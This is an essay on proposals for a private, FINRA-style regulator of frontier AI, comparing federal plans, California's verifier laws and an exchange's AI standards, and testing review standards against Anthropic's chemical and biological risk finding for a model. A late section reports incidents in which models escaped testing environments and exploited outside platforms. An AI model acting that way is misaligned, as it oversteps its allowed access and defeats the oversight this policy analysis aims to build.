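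Until then the government had dealt with worrying models one at a time. Claims Journal, which carried the Bloomberg report, says U.S. export controls in June led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems officials had found. According to Thomas, informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions. Developers had little idea in advance what the government would object to, which helps explain why some of them wanted a regulator.

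### Four proposals and their gaps

Hassabis's plan is the best known. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the leading labs would pay for the body and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community. The body would write and run the tests, including the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier". It would work with government agencies and national laboratories on national security. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could require them for any model distributed in the United States.

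A voluntary phase would give the body time to learn whether its tests measure anything useful, but a developer that disliked its result could presumably release the model anyway. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who leads research at the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, said he understood the pragmatic case for starting this way but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards.

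Google's FARO would cover foreign models as well as American ones, according to Thomas. In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals.

Bessent's plan is known only through people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. It would create an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks, would help set its safety standards. Bloomberg called the regulator an "agency" but compared it to FINRA, which is a private corporation, so its legal status is uncertain. It was also unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

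Thomas complained at the end of July that the existing proposals did not describe who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer contested a finding. If he is right, those proposals also lack a standard of review for contested findings. His own design includes a route for appeals but doesn't specify one either.

| | Thomas | Google's FARO | Hassabis | Bessent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
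| Who writes the tests? | The private body's technical staff | The private body, on FINRA's pattern | The private body, with government agencies and laboratories | Unclear, though finance and AI companies would help set standards |
| Who decides whether a model passes? | The body's enforcement staff, then an adjudicator if the developer objects | Not stated | The body runs the tests; final decision not stated | Not stated |
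| Who supervises? | A new agency built from a federal testing center | A federal agency | The federal government | The SEC, in an unclear role |
| What is the standard of review? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who may appeal? | The developer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Members, money and the board

Thomas would make membership compulsory for any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used in training. Only a handful of models on the market exceed this threshold. The supervising agency, rather than the private body, would update the threshold, because established companies would otherwise set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

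The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. NERC's fees reach electricity customers in much the same way. Under Hassabis's plan, the labs would pay the body more directly, so a large developer unhappy with its test results would have more leverage over the budget.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on Thomas's board by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, to keep the industry from installing friendly outsiders and the independent governors from picking people the industry would ignore. Thomas modeled the board on FINRA's present one, but three months later FINRA asked the SEC to let it give industry the larger share of seats.

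Thomas relies on the private body's board for independence because the president can now fire the leaders of any agency that might supervise the body. Only the board could remove its own members, which might protect a safety test from a president who wanted a particular company to pass or fail. This arrangement also gives constitutional challengers an easy argument, since Thomas openly recommends the private body as a way to keep power out of the president's reach.

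### A deadline and a fallback rule

A private regulator might write one set of rules that satisfied its statute and then stop. Thomas tries to prevent this by combining FERC's power to order a proposal with the SEC's power to write a rule itself. The supervisor in Thomas's proposal could request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline set in the statute, and impose its own rule if the private body failed to respond adequately.

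Suppose the supervisor asked for a rule on testing models that developers use only inside their own companies, and the private body had 120 days to answer. If the body missed the deadline, or proposed only that developers keep notes of whatever tests they chose to run, the supervisor could write the rule itself. Developers would know this from the start and would probably prefer to draft a serious rule themselves. FERC, by contrast, would have to send the weak proposal back and wait for another.

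The threat that the supervisor will write a rule itself should produce rules faster than FERC's power alone. The industry held up FERC's order on facility ratings for more than four years, partly by voting down a draft that complied with it. But the threat only works if the supervisor could write a competent rule, and government's lack of expertise is one of the main reasons for having a private body. An agency without good engineers might have to accept a mediocre proposal because its own would be worse.

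Thomas also worries that a supervisor might use this power for political ends. He would confine its edits to subjects listed in the statute, require public comment on its requests and make it give reasons for its rules. Courts could settle disputes, and would probably spend some time deciding what counts as an adequate response, much as FERC and NERC argued about what counted as "a specific matter".

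The supervisor would have to approve every rule before it took effect, even rules the supervisor had requested. Thomas includes this requirement to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine.

### Contesting a failed test

Under Thomas's design, developers could not deploy a model until it had passed safety evaluations, even if they planned to use it only internally. Technical staff would design the evaluations. Separate enforcement staff would run them and audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release.

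A developer that contested a finding would first enter a process meant to fix the problem rather than punish. Thomas expects formal adjudication to be rare. A developer that lost in adjudication could appeal to the private body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Brokers follow a similar route when they appeal a FINRA hearing panel's decision.

The private body would mostly impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model or stricter monitoring of a repeat offender. The government supervisor would handle major violations that called for large fines or suspending a model already in use. This division would avoid much of the problem in *Alpine*, because a government agency would impose the sanctions most likely to ruin a company.

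The missing standard of review matters most when the supervisor reviews the body's findings. For example, the body's staff might fail a model for giving too much help with a dangerous pathogen, while the developer's biologists think the staff misread the answers. If the supervisor reviewed the finding as the SEC reviews FINRA discipline, it would weigh the evidence afresh. If Congress told it to give "due weight" to the body's expertise, it might uphold the finding despite having doubts. Thomas's design would work with either rule, but developers would have a much better chance of winning under the first.

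The route is also open only to developers, so a scientist who thought the body had passed a dangerous model could not appeal. The supervisor could act, but only if someone there noticed the mistake. It could then bring its own case, since Thomas gives it power to enforce the rules directly, and it could sanction the body for neglecting its duty to enforce them.

### The SEC or a testing center

Bessent's choice of the SEC makes some sense because no agency has more experience supervising SROs. But Congress has given FERC similar authority over NERC, and the FTC authority over the horseracing regulator, so Kahn overstates the point in writing that only the SEC has explicit statutory authority to oversee SROs. Congress could choose any agency to oversee one for AI.

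The SEC lacks the technical expertise to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and Thomas notes that it also lacks the necessary security-clearance arrangements. It is now exposed to political pressure as well. Beyoud and Gray (2026) report in *SEC plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term for AI* that President Trump announced in late November that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would soon make Trump's preferred name for AI mandatory. The SEC would probably need a formal rulemaking to make companies use the term, and a company could challenge the rule under the First Amendment. Although the name hardly matters, a president willing to announce the SEC's decisions for it might do the same with a safety standard.

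Thomas would instead build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing frontier models. He argues, citing OpenAI's June policy paper, that CAISI already has the core expertise. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator, so Thomas would move its testing work into a separate agency within Commerce and leave other jobs, such as writing technical standards, at NIST.

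CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic, and that people believed CAISI had lost influence in disputes among agencies. CAISI would need much firmer political support to supervise the companies it now tests.

Thomas thinks the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would protect them from antitrust claims while they wrote testing guidelines together. CAISI would approve the guidelines, and federal agencies could then refuse to buy from companies that ignored them. A company that sold nothing to the government would have much less reason to comply, and only a statute could make membership compulsory and the rules binding.

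### From Bessent's plan to a voluntary accord

In July, Bessent's plan was with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and one of Bloomberg's sources said Trump had not reviewed it. The administration was also considering other proposals. It is unclear what happened to the plan after that.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the project on September 15 and traced it to Hassabis's proposal. Several researchers had resigned that month with public warnings about AI, but *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites CNN's reporting that the talks had already begun.

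Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he did not oppose guardrails but wanted to know who would write them and whose interests they would protect. His objection has some precedent, since the early NASD gave its members wholesale prices that outsiders could not get. The objection is strongest against a body that three companies design among themselves. Thomas's version would partly address the objection through elected industry seats and an independent majority, although Cohere, as a foreign company, would still have no vote.

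Trump had dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and the White House settled for a much weaker arrangement than Bessent's plan. On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes it as voluntary and nonbinding. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

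The accord adds an outside check on the companies, but it does not let a private body write rules for them or an agency enforce an auditor's findings. It is closer to the voluntary NERC of 1968 than to the NERC that Congress empowered in 2005, and the utilities had more reason to police one another than these companies do.

No federal law had followed by November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still offering "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Lorica (2026) had predicted in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that such proposals would be taken more seriously if Democrats gained seats. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

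### California licenses the checkers

California has gone further than the federal government, using a different structure. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed. SB 813 establishes a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom has ordered state agencies to implement both quickly.

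FINRA has no competitor for its members' registration, whereas California's approach allows many verifiers. The state mainly controls who may do the checking. It can refuse to register an auditor who owns shares in the company being audited, but a registered auditor can still reach a wrong conclusion, and a registry alone gives nobody the power to overturn it.

California's registry is roughly equivalent to the list of approved verifiers that FERC declined to require for CIP-014, NERC's standard on physical attacks. It does less to counter a company's incentive to pick the most lenient verifier.

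That incentive grows if a favorable report protects the company in court. As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private certifiers and given developers of certified models a defense against some lawsuits. FERC refused to give utilities a comparable safe harbor under CIP-014.

On November 18 Newsom released recommendations for a stricter system. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. The experts who advised on the report included Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has long argued that governments should license private regulators and supervise their results. Most of the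 recommendations would presumably need new legislation.

California is also still working out how to apply SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers, which relies largely on disclosure. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### A stock exchange's safety standards

An exchange can propose rules for its listed companies without waiting for a new law. The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE), a small exchange for companies that commit to long-term policies, has proposed such rules for AI. They would require annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (December 1, 2026).

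Long-Term Stock Exchange's *Regulation Resources* explains that the exchange (LTSE) has regulatory authority over its broker-dealer members and its listed companies. A listing standard would therefore bind only companies that chose to list there. Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on November 19, so LTSE's standards would not apply to it unless it took a second listing. A second listing would be possible but voluntary. LTSE's first two listed companies, Asana and Twilio, kept their New York Stock Exchange listings when they joined in 2021.

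Exchanges compete for listings, so if one required an annual safety examination, the others might not follow, and a company that disliked the examination could list almost anywhere else. The New York Stock Exchange requires its companies to have an internal audit function, which assesses how they manage risk, but Nasdaq does not. In August 2026, the New York exchange proposed giving newly listed companies five years instead of one to set up this function, according to Mondaq's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Function Transition Period* (2026).

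LTSE used this route in June 2019, when it proposed Rule 14.425, which would require listed companies to develop and publish certain long-term policies (SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019)). The exchange says in *Listing Standards* that the SEC approved its long-term principles. An outside examination would be more demanding than publishing a policy, and much would depend on who chose the examiner.

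The SEC has to decide whether the AI standards are consistent with the Exchange Act, which bars an exchange from using its authority to regulate matters unrelated to the Act's purposes. Under the Fifth Circuit's Nasdaq ruling, investors' interest in a subject does not by itself make it related to those purposes.

LTSE has a better argument than Nasdaq had. When a company selling shares describes its safeguards as strong, that claim affects the share price, and an independent examination can show whether it is true. Checking such claims is fairly close to preventing fraud, which the Fifth Circuit accepted as a purpose of the Act. The argument is weaker for harms that would fall almost entirely on people who own no shares. An examiner who looked for ways a model might help someone make a pathogen would be protecting the public more than investors, even though a disaster would probably also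 ruin the company.

The court where opponents sued would matter too. Someone harmed by an SEC approval can challenge it in the D.C. Circuit or in the appeals court for the place where they live or have their main office. An objector in Texas could therefore choose the Fifth Circuit, where the Nasdaq ruling binds future panels.

The SEC may not be sympathetic to LTSE's proposal in any case. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that Atkins rebuffed a call for more AI disclosure, saying that existing rules already cover anything material. But he was objecting to new requirements from the SEC, and that objection would not justify rejecting LTSE's proposal if it fits the Act.

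Congress could avoid the dispute about the Act's purposes by writing a requirement for all public companies. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article, suggests modeling one on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That law requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and it requires many public companies to have an independent auditor check the assessment. The article suggests extending both requirements to critical AI safety controls. Developers that stay private would still not be covered.

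### The case for a government regulator

Anthropic wants the government to make the final decision on whether a company can release a model. Amodei's November 30 outline would require developers to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally. Government agencies or licensed independent organizations would test it for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and the regulator could ban a model that proved too dangerous. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" inside companies. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

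Amodei's main reason is that voluntary measures by individual companies are not enough, and that only a law can make every company comply. His outline still gives private testers a large role, but they would resemble California's verifiers more than FINRA because they would assess models without writing the rules. Anthropic also took part in the September talks on a standards body, so it evidently considers the two approaches compatible.

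OpenAI's position is also mixed. In its June paper, OpenAI favored building on CAISI, where government scientists already test models, but three months later it announced the work on a private body. The two approaches could be compatible if CAISI supervised the private body, as Thomas suggests, but would conflict if both bodies claimed the final decision on a model.

Other groups would leave rulemaking to the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a regulator that sets minimum standards using evidence from industry, government and independent researchers. The regulator could never lower a standard, so a test could stay in place long after researchers had found it useless. The government could also intervene against an imminent threat that the standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review. Few other proposals provide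 for review of emergency decisions.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The idea comes from the government's categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies. Developers would still have to determine which level their models had reached, but they would no longer define the levels themselves.

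FINRA's record gives these critics some support. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who said that FINRA's fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG, a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits, found that FINRA did not use the label in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 firms that it thought qualified. SLCG relied on public data, so FINRA may have known things about those firms that SLCG did not.

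Some people want neither a private body nor a new regulator. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely, would rather apply existing laws to the uses of AI in each industry. He sees the point of making labs evaluate a model before they use it to develop the next one, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that the model was safe enough. Existing laws would work well for a faulty medical device, but less well when the danger comes from a model that nobody has sold yet. At the other extreme, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, which would make review of a developer's safeguards irrelevant for the most capable systems.

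Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government regulator most of the advantages he claims for a private one, including industry funding and freedom from the ordinary federal pay scale. He doubts that it would, and says it has never given a direct regulator these features. No direct regulator has all of them, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay. It still pays its examiners far less than the $1 million a year that Thomas thinks good AI engineers cost, and this pay gap may be the hardest of his points for supporters of a government regulator to answer.

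## Whether this structure suits review of AI risk judgments

None of the four proposals states a standard of review, so it helps to apply several standards to a real determination by a developer. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of protection. According to the *System Card* (2026), Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

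### What Anthropic decided about Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could give a well-resourced team the extremely specialized expertise needed for a novel one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic had come to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

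*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the public evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it is. The model fell short on strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

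Anthropic also used automated tests. In one, human participants had up to two to three hours to design RNA sequences. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The outside reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They price the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour.

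But equal spending would not make the test adequate. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could easily afford more than $50 of tokens. If the model does much better with a larger budget, Anthropic's test understates what such a team could get from it.

The outside reviewers nevertheless agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably had not reached CB-2. They mainly criticized Anthropic for disclosing no third-party assessment of this risk, although it had let outsiders test an early version of the model for other dangers.

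### Is the finding "consistent with" a statute?

Suppose Congress prohibited developers from releasing a CB-2 model without stricter safeguards, and told an agency to approve a developer's finding only if the finding was consistent with that law. No such law exists, but the SEC's review of exchange rules shows roughly how the test would work.

The agency would need the red-teaming transcripts, the experts' scores and the automated results. It would also need to know who the experts were and whether they had ties to Anthropic. The SEC lost *Susquehanna* partly because it had not asked such questions about the clearing house's experts. If the evidence satisfied the agency, it would have to approve the finding even if it would have designed the tests differently. If the evidence left it unsure, it would have to reject the finding.

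Anthropic might well lose a close case under that burden. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June system card that also covers Mythos 5, the company found that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Developers might write less candidly if they expected an agency to quote such statements against them, so the agency should base its decision on the test results rather than on how confident the developer sounds.

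Congress would also have to define the threshold, because Anthropic can reword its own. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company replaced a description of assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new threshold, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, although the new threshold sounds harder to reach.

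An exchange has to file even an interpretation of its existing rules, and the SEC can suspend that interpretation. Anthropic did not have to file its rewording of the threshold with anyone. The old wording might have covered a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers, so the rewording could have decided the result for Mythos 5. A reviewer who checked only whether the evidence fit the current threshold would not notice this.

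### Due weight to Anthropic's experts

A reviewer that gave Anthropic the due weight that FERC gives NERC could accept the judgment of the company's experts on some questions where its own staff had doubts. For example, it might accept their view that a model's plans for a weapon showed poor strategic judgment, because they had spent hours working with the model.

Due weight would not help with the RNA test, where the problem is missing evidence. FERC sent back the western reserve standard because the regional body had not studied whether the grid could safely go longer without full reserves. A reviewer following FERC would probably remand Anthropic's finding too, and ask how the model's score changes as its token budget grows. If the score levelled off well below a million tokens, Anthropic could answer the objection with a graph of score against token budget.

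Moot argues that FERC should approve any standard for which NERC gives a rational explanation. Anthropic would probably win immediately under that test, since a reasonable biologist could reach its conclusion from the red-teaming alone. The choice between these two readings of "due weight" could decide whether the developer had to do more work.

### Deciding the matter afresh

An agency reviewing the finding de novo would need biologists and chemists, some with security clearances. It would also need people skilled at getting good work out of a model, because an inexperienced tester can easily mistake their own failure for the model's.

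The outside reviewers owed Anthropic no deference and still agreed with its conclusion, which is some evidence that the conclusion would hold up under de novo review. But the reviewers saw only public information. An agency with the full transcripts might find that the model gave one expert excellent advice and that the other experts asked poor questions.

De novo review also leaves open how sure the agency must be. The SEC upholds a FINRA finding if the violation was more likely than not. Suppose an agency used that test and thought there was a hypothetical 30 percent chance that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2. It would uphold Anthropic's finding that the model had not, even though a 30 percent chance would justify considerable caution. Congress could require more confidence before a release, but the agency would still have to rely on judgment because nobody can yet measure these probabilities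 well.

The agency would also need the power to order more tests or run its own. Otherwise, as in Kielczewski's appeal, it could miss evidence that was never in the record.

### An outside verifier and written reasons

CIP-014 requires a grid company to respond in writing if it rejects a recommendation from its outside verifier. Under a similar rule, a verifier would have examined Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1 before the release. Judging by the LessWrong review, the verifier might have recommended that Anthropic recruit more experts and either raise the token budget or justify it. Anthropic could have rejected these recommendations for technical reasons, but it could not have written only that more tests would delay the launch.

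Copying CIP-014 exactly would not have achieved even this. A grid company has to answer a recommendation only if it is to add a substation to the company's list or remove one. The outside reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticized its methods, so the duty to give reasons would not have applied. An AI version should cover recommendations about testing as well as about the result.

Outsiders can do this work if they have access. The LessWrong reviewers point to SecureBio's report on an earlier Anthropic risk report as a model for assessors who see all the non-public data and can ask follow-up questions. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic recently gave six external researchers the same access to its internal systems and safety practices as an employee. But a developer can usually refuse to give it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*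 notes that companies grant access at their own discretion, under nondisclosure agreements and one release at a time.

Funding could also compromise an assessor's independence. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand the capacity for independent assessments, and Accenture will contribute another $1 billion. Independent assessors are scarce, so the investment could help a lot. But an assessor that depended on this money could still count as "unaffiliated" under CIP-014, which defines affiliation by corporate ownership and control rather than by funding.

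### If a standards body made the finding

Suppose an AI standards body, rather than Anthropic, had tested Mythos 5.1 and found it below CB-2. The supervising agency would have better reasons to give the finding weight. The body would earn nothing from the release, and it could run the same tests with the same token budget on several companies' models. The body's record would also include any objections from Anthropic.

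Congress made independence from grid companies a condition of NERC's certification, so the weight FERC must give NERC's judgments rests on that independence as well as on technical knowledge. Anthropic's biologists might know more than the standards body's, but their employer can sell the model more widely if they find it safe. Even if they are honest, they may stop testing once they have the answer the company needs. A reviewer may find their evidence persuasive, but has no reason to resolve any remaining doubts in their favor.

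An agency could still defer to Anthropic by accident if it gave due weight to an approval that rested on Anthropic's own tests. A standards body with only five biologists, for example, might approve the finding after reading the system card, without repeating any of the tests. The agency could avoid this deference by requiring the body to identify which results came from Anthropic, and by giving weight only to the body's own work.

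The body's independence would need checking too. FINRA's attempt to reduce the public share of its board shows that a private regulator may later try to undo protections of its independence. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded AI evaluation with the credit-rating agencies that bond issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes using only non-industry money to write the specifications for what counts as safe, and spending the companies' money on shared testing tools. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) gives self-regulatory bodies a narrow role and thinks they cannot replace public oversight.

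A standards body can also be too harsh. Staff who expect blame for a disaster but none for a delay have a reason to fail borderline models. The industry members of its board might work for Anthropic's competitors. Thomas counts this rivalry as an advantage, because members will want the body to investigate their competitors. But it is also a reason to doubt a finding that keeps a rival's model off the market. FERC is not allowed to defer to NERC on competition, and an AI supervisor should not defer to the standards body on it either.

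### Do the old conditions hold?

| Condition | FINRA and NERC | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | More than 3,000 brokerages and more than 1,800 grid companies | A handful of developers |
| Evidence of danger | Trading records, customer complaints and past outages | Expert opinion and tests that improving models soon outgrow |
| Time | 45 to 240 days for the SEC to decide on a rule; 15 months to almost six years from a FERC order to an enforceable standard | Five Anthropic system cards in 96 days |
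| Reversing a mistake | FINRA can return a fine, and operators can restore power | A company can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall copied weights or dangerous knowledge |
| Supervisor's experts | SEC examiners and FERC engineers | Few government testers, and the SEC lacks the technical expertise |

FINRA can compare a brokerage's controls with those of hundreds of similar firms, and it can usually find panel members from companies with little connection to the accused. A body of six AI developers could do neither. Voting would also be awkward, because if each developer had an equal vote and a standard needed two-thirds support, any three could block it.

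But having so few developers makes much closer examination practical. If six developers each hosted a team the size of Anthropic's six-person group of outside researchers, they would need only 36 people in total. FINRA could hardly place a permanent team in every brokerage. For risk determinations, closer examination probably makes up for having fewer firms to compare. Hearing panels would still need members from outside the developers.

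The lack of settled measures is harder to overcome. The Council on Foreign Relations article says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top of a test's scale, and results often come without a statement of uncertainty. *Section 2*, a summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model had outgrown many concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low involved judgment calls.

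Grid regulation has unsettled measures too. NERC's members were still confused about how to assess "instability" almost a decade after CIP-014 took effect, and regulators could not wait for perfect tests. But the western grid operators had 15 years of equipment failures to count. Nobody has a comparable record of novel weapons developed with AI, and it would be terrible if enough were developed to compile one. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether failure in a test predicts failure in a real weapons project.

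*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels?* proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, with triggers based on partial evidence. A developer would set the triggers before seeing its results, which would leave less room for motivated reasoning. It is also easier for a reviewer to check whether a score passed a trigger than whether an expert's overall impression was right. A clear trigger could still measure the wrong skill, so someone outside the company should review the choice of trigger too.

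### Months of review and weeks between releases

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated May 28. Mythos 5 followed on June 9, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30. Opus 5 came out on July 24 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The longest gap between these dates was 39 days, shorter than the SEC's first deadline for deciding on a proposed rule. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. At Anthropic's pace that summer, about 15 system cards would appear between audits.

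These figures exaggerate the problem, because most of those models did not extend what Anthropic could already do. The company said that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, and that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. That leaves only Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which came out 12 weeks apart. A reviewer could closely examine models that advance the frontier and check the others more quickly. Anthropic already does something like this, and released Sonnet 5.5 with the chemical and biological protections it had used for Opus 5.

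The reviewer would still have to confirm that a supposedly weaker model was also weaker in biology, because a model can be worse overall but better at one dangerous task. An automated comparison might take days, whereas another round of expert red-teaming could take weeks.

Developers can also slow down. Common Dreams quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He offered this as an example for other companies, so he evidently thinks the release schedule can change. Still, one company's voluntary delay may not last if its competitors keep going, and an agency that takes years to write a standard cannot expect every developer to wait.

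### What staged release can correct

A company that wrongly approves a model may be able to limit the harm by releasing it in stages. Anthropic's two versions of the same model are one example. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes another, a biology model available only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security. If these users find a serious weakness, OpenAI can restrict the model before the public has access.

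Limiting a model's release or adding safeguards is the best answer to the fear that AI mistakes are irreversible. A reviewer doesn't have to be certain that a model is safe for everyone if the company releases it only to a thousand known users. Developers can also add safeguards without first settling whether a model has reached a threshold. According to the LessWrong post on warning levels, Anthropic added safeguards for both CB-1 and CB-2 with Mythos 5, even though it judged that the model had reached only CB-1.

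Staged release works much less well once someone has copied the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that publishes its weights can no longer withdraw the model. Staged release also does little about danger inside the company, since the first stage is usually internal use. Random Lengths News reports dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The reviewer has to act before internal use begins to address these dangers.

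The users admitted in a staged release may also be unlikely to find a weakness. Careful scientists at approved institutes have little reason to try to make a weapon, so months of use without incident would show only that legitimate customers had not caused a disaster. The developer would need to keep paying people to attack the model during the trial.

### Finding people who can review the evidence

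The supervising agency needs enough experts to be able to disagree with a developer or a standards body. The Council on Foreign Relations article says the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and these people increasingly work for private companies. Without them, an agency could announce de novo review and still accept the results of whichever side explained them better.

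The Cato Institute proposes dividing the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already has expertise in the subject. The Department of Health and Human Services would supervise the body for biological risks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the one for cyberattacks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would define which models count as frontier and set minimum requirements for all the evaluators.

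This would give each supervisor some relevant expertise from the start. But a CB-2 finding requires knowing both biology and how to get a model's best performance, and government biologists may not know the second. Mythos 5.1 would also have had to go through several bodies, which might disagree about whether to release it. Cato acknowledges that developers might seek out the most lenient body. One supervisor with a few strong technical teams would be simpler, if it could hire them.

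Secrecy would make hiring harder. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a major espionage target and that its findings would be national security secrets. FERC and NERC already handle secret evidence about substations, and NERC's Secure Evidence Locker is a useful precedent. Reviewing an AI model is harder because the reviewer has to run the model as well as read about it.

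### Matching the review to the decision

Cato also argues that the strictness of review should depend on the decision. Routine audits need less procedure than an order that keeps a product off the market. The table below applies that idea to the main parts of the two older regimes.

| Part of the older regimes | General testing standard | Single release | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency approval before a decision takes effect | Transfers well | Needs a faster form, mainly for the most capable models | Transfers well for sanctions a company could not recover from |
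| Due weight | Transfers for the standards body's technical work | Transfers only for tests the body ran itself | Unsuitable |
| De novo review | Too demanding as a routine test | Suitable for close or disputed findings | Transfers well |
| Outside verification with written reasons | Useful as evidence | Transfers with a stronger duty to report | Useful as evidence |
| Approval when the agency misses a deadline | Too risky | Too risky, except perhaps for minor updates | Unsuitable |

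A general testing standard is closest to what the SEC and FERC already review. For example, the standards body might propose that developers test each model at several token budgets and report all the scores. The agency could publish the proposal, hear objections from biologists and rival companies, and give due weight to the body's reasons. An error in the standard would affect every developer, but the agency could order a revision before the next round of releases.

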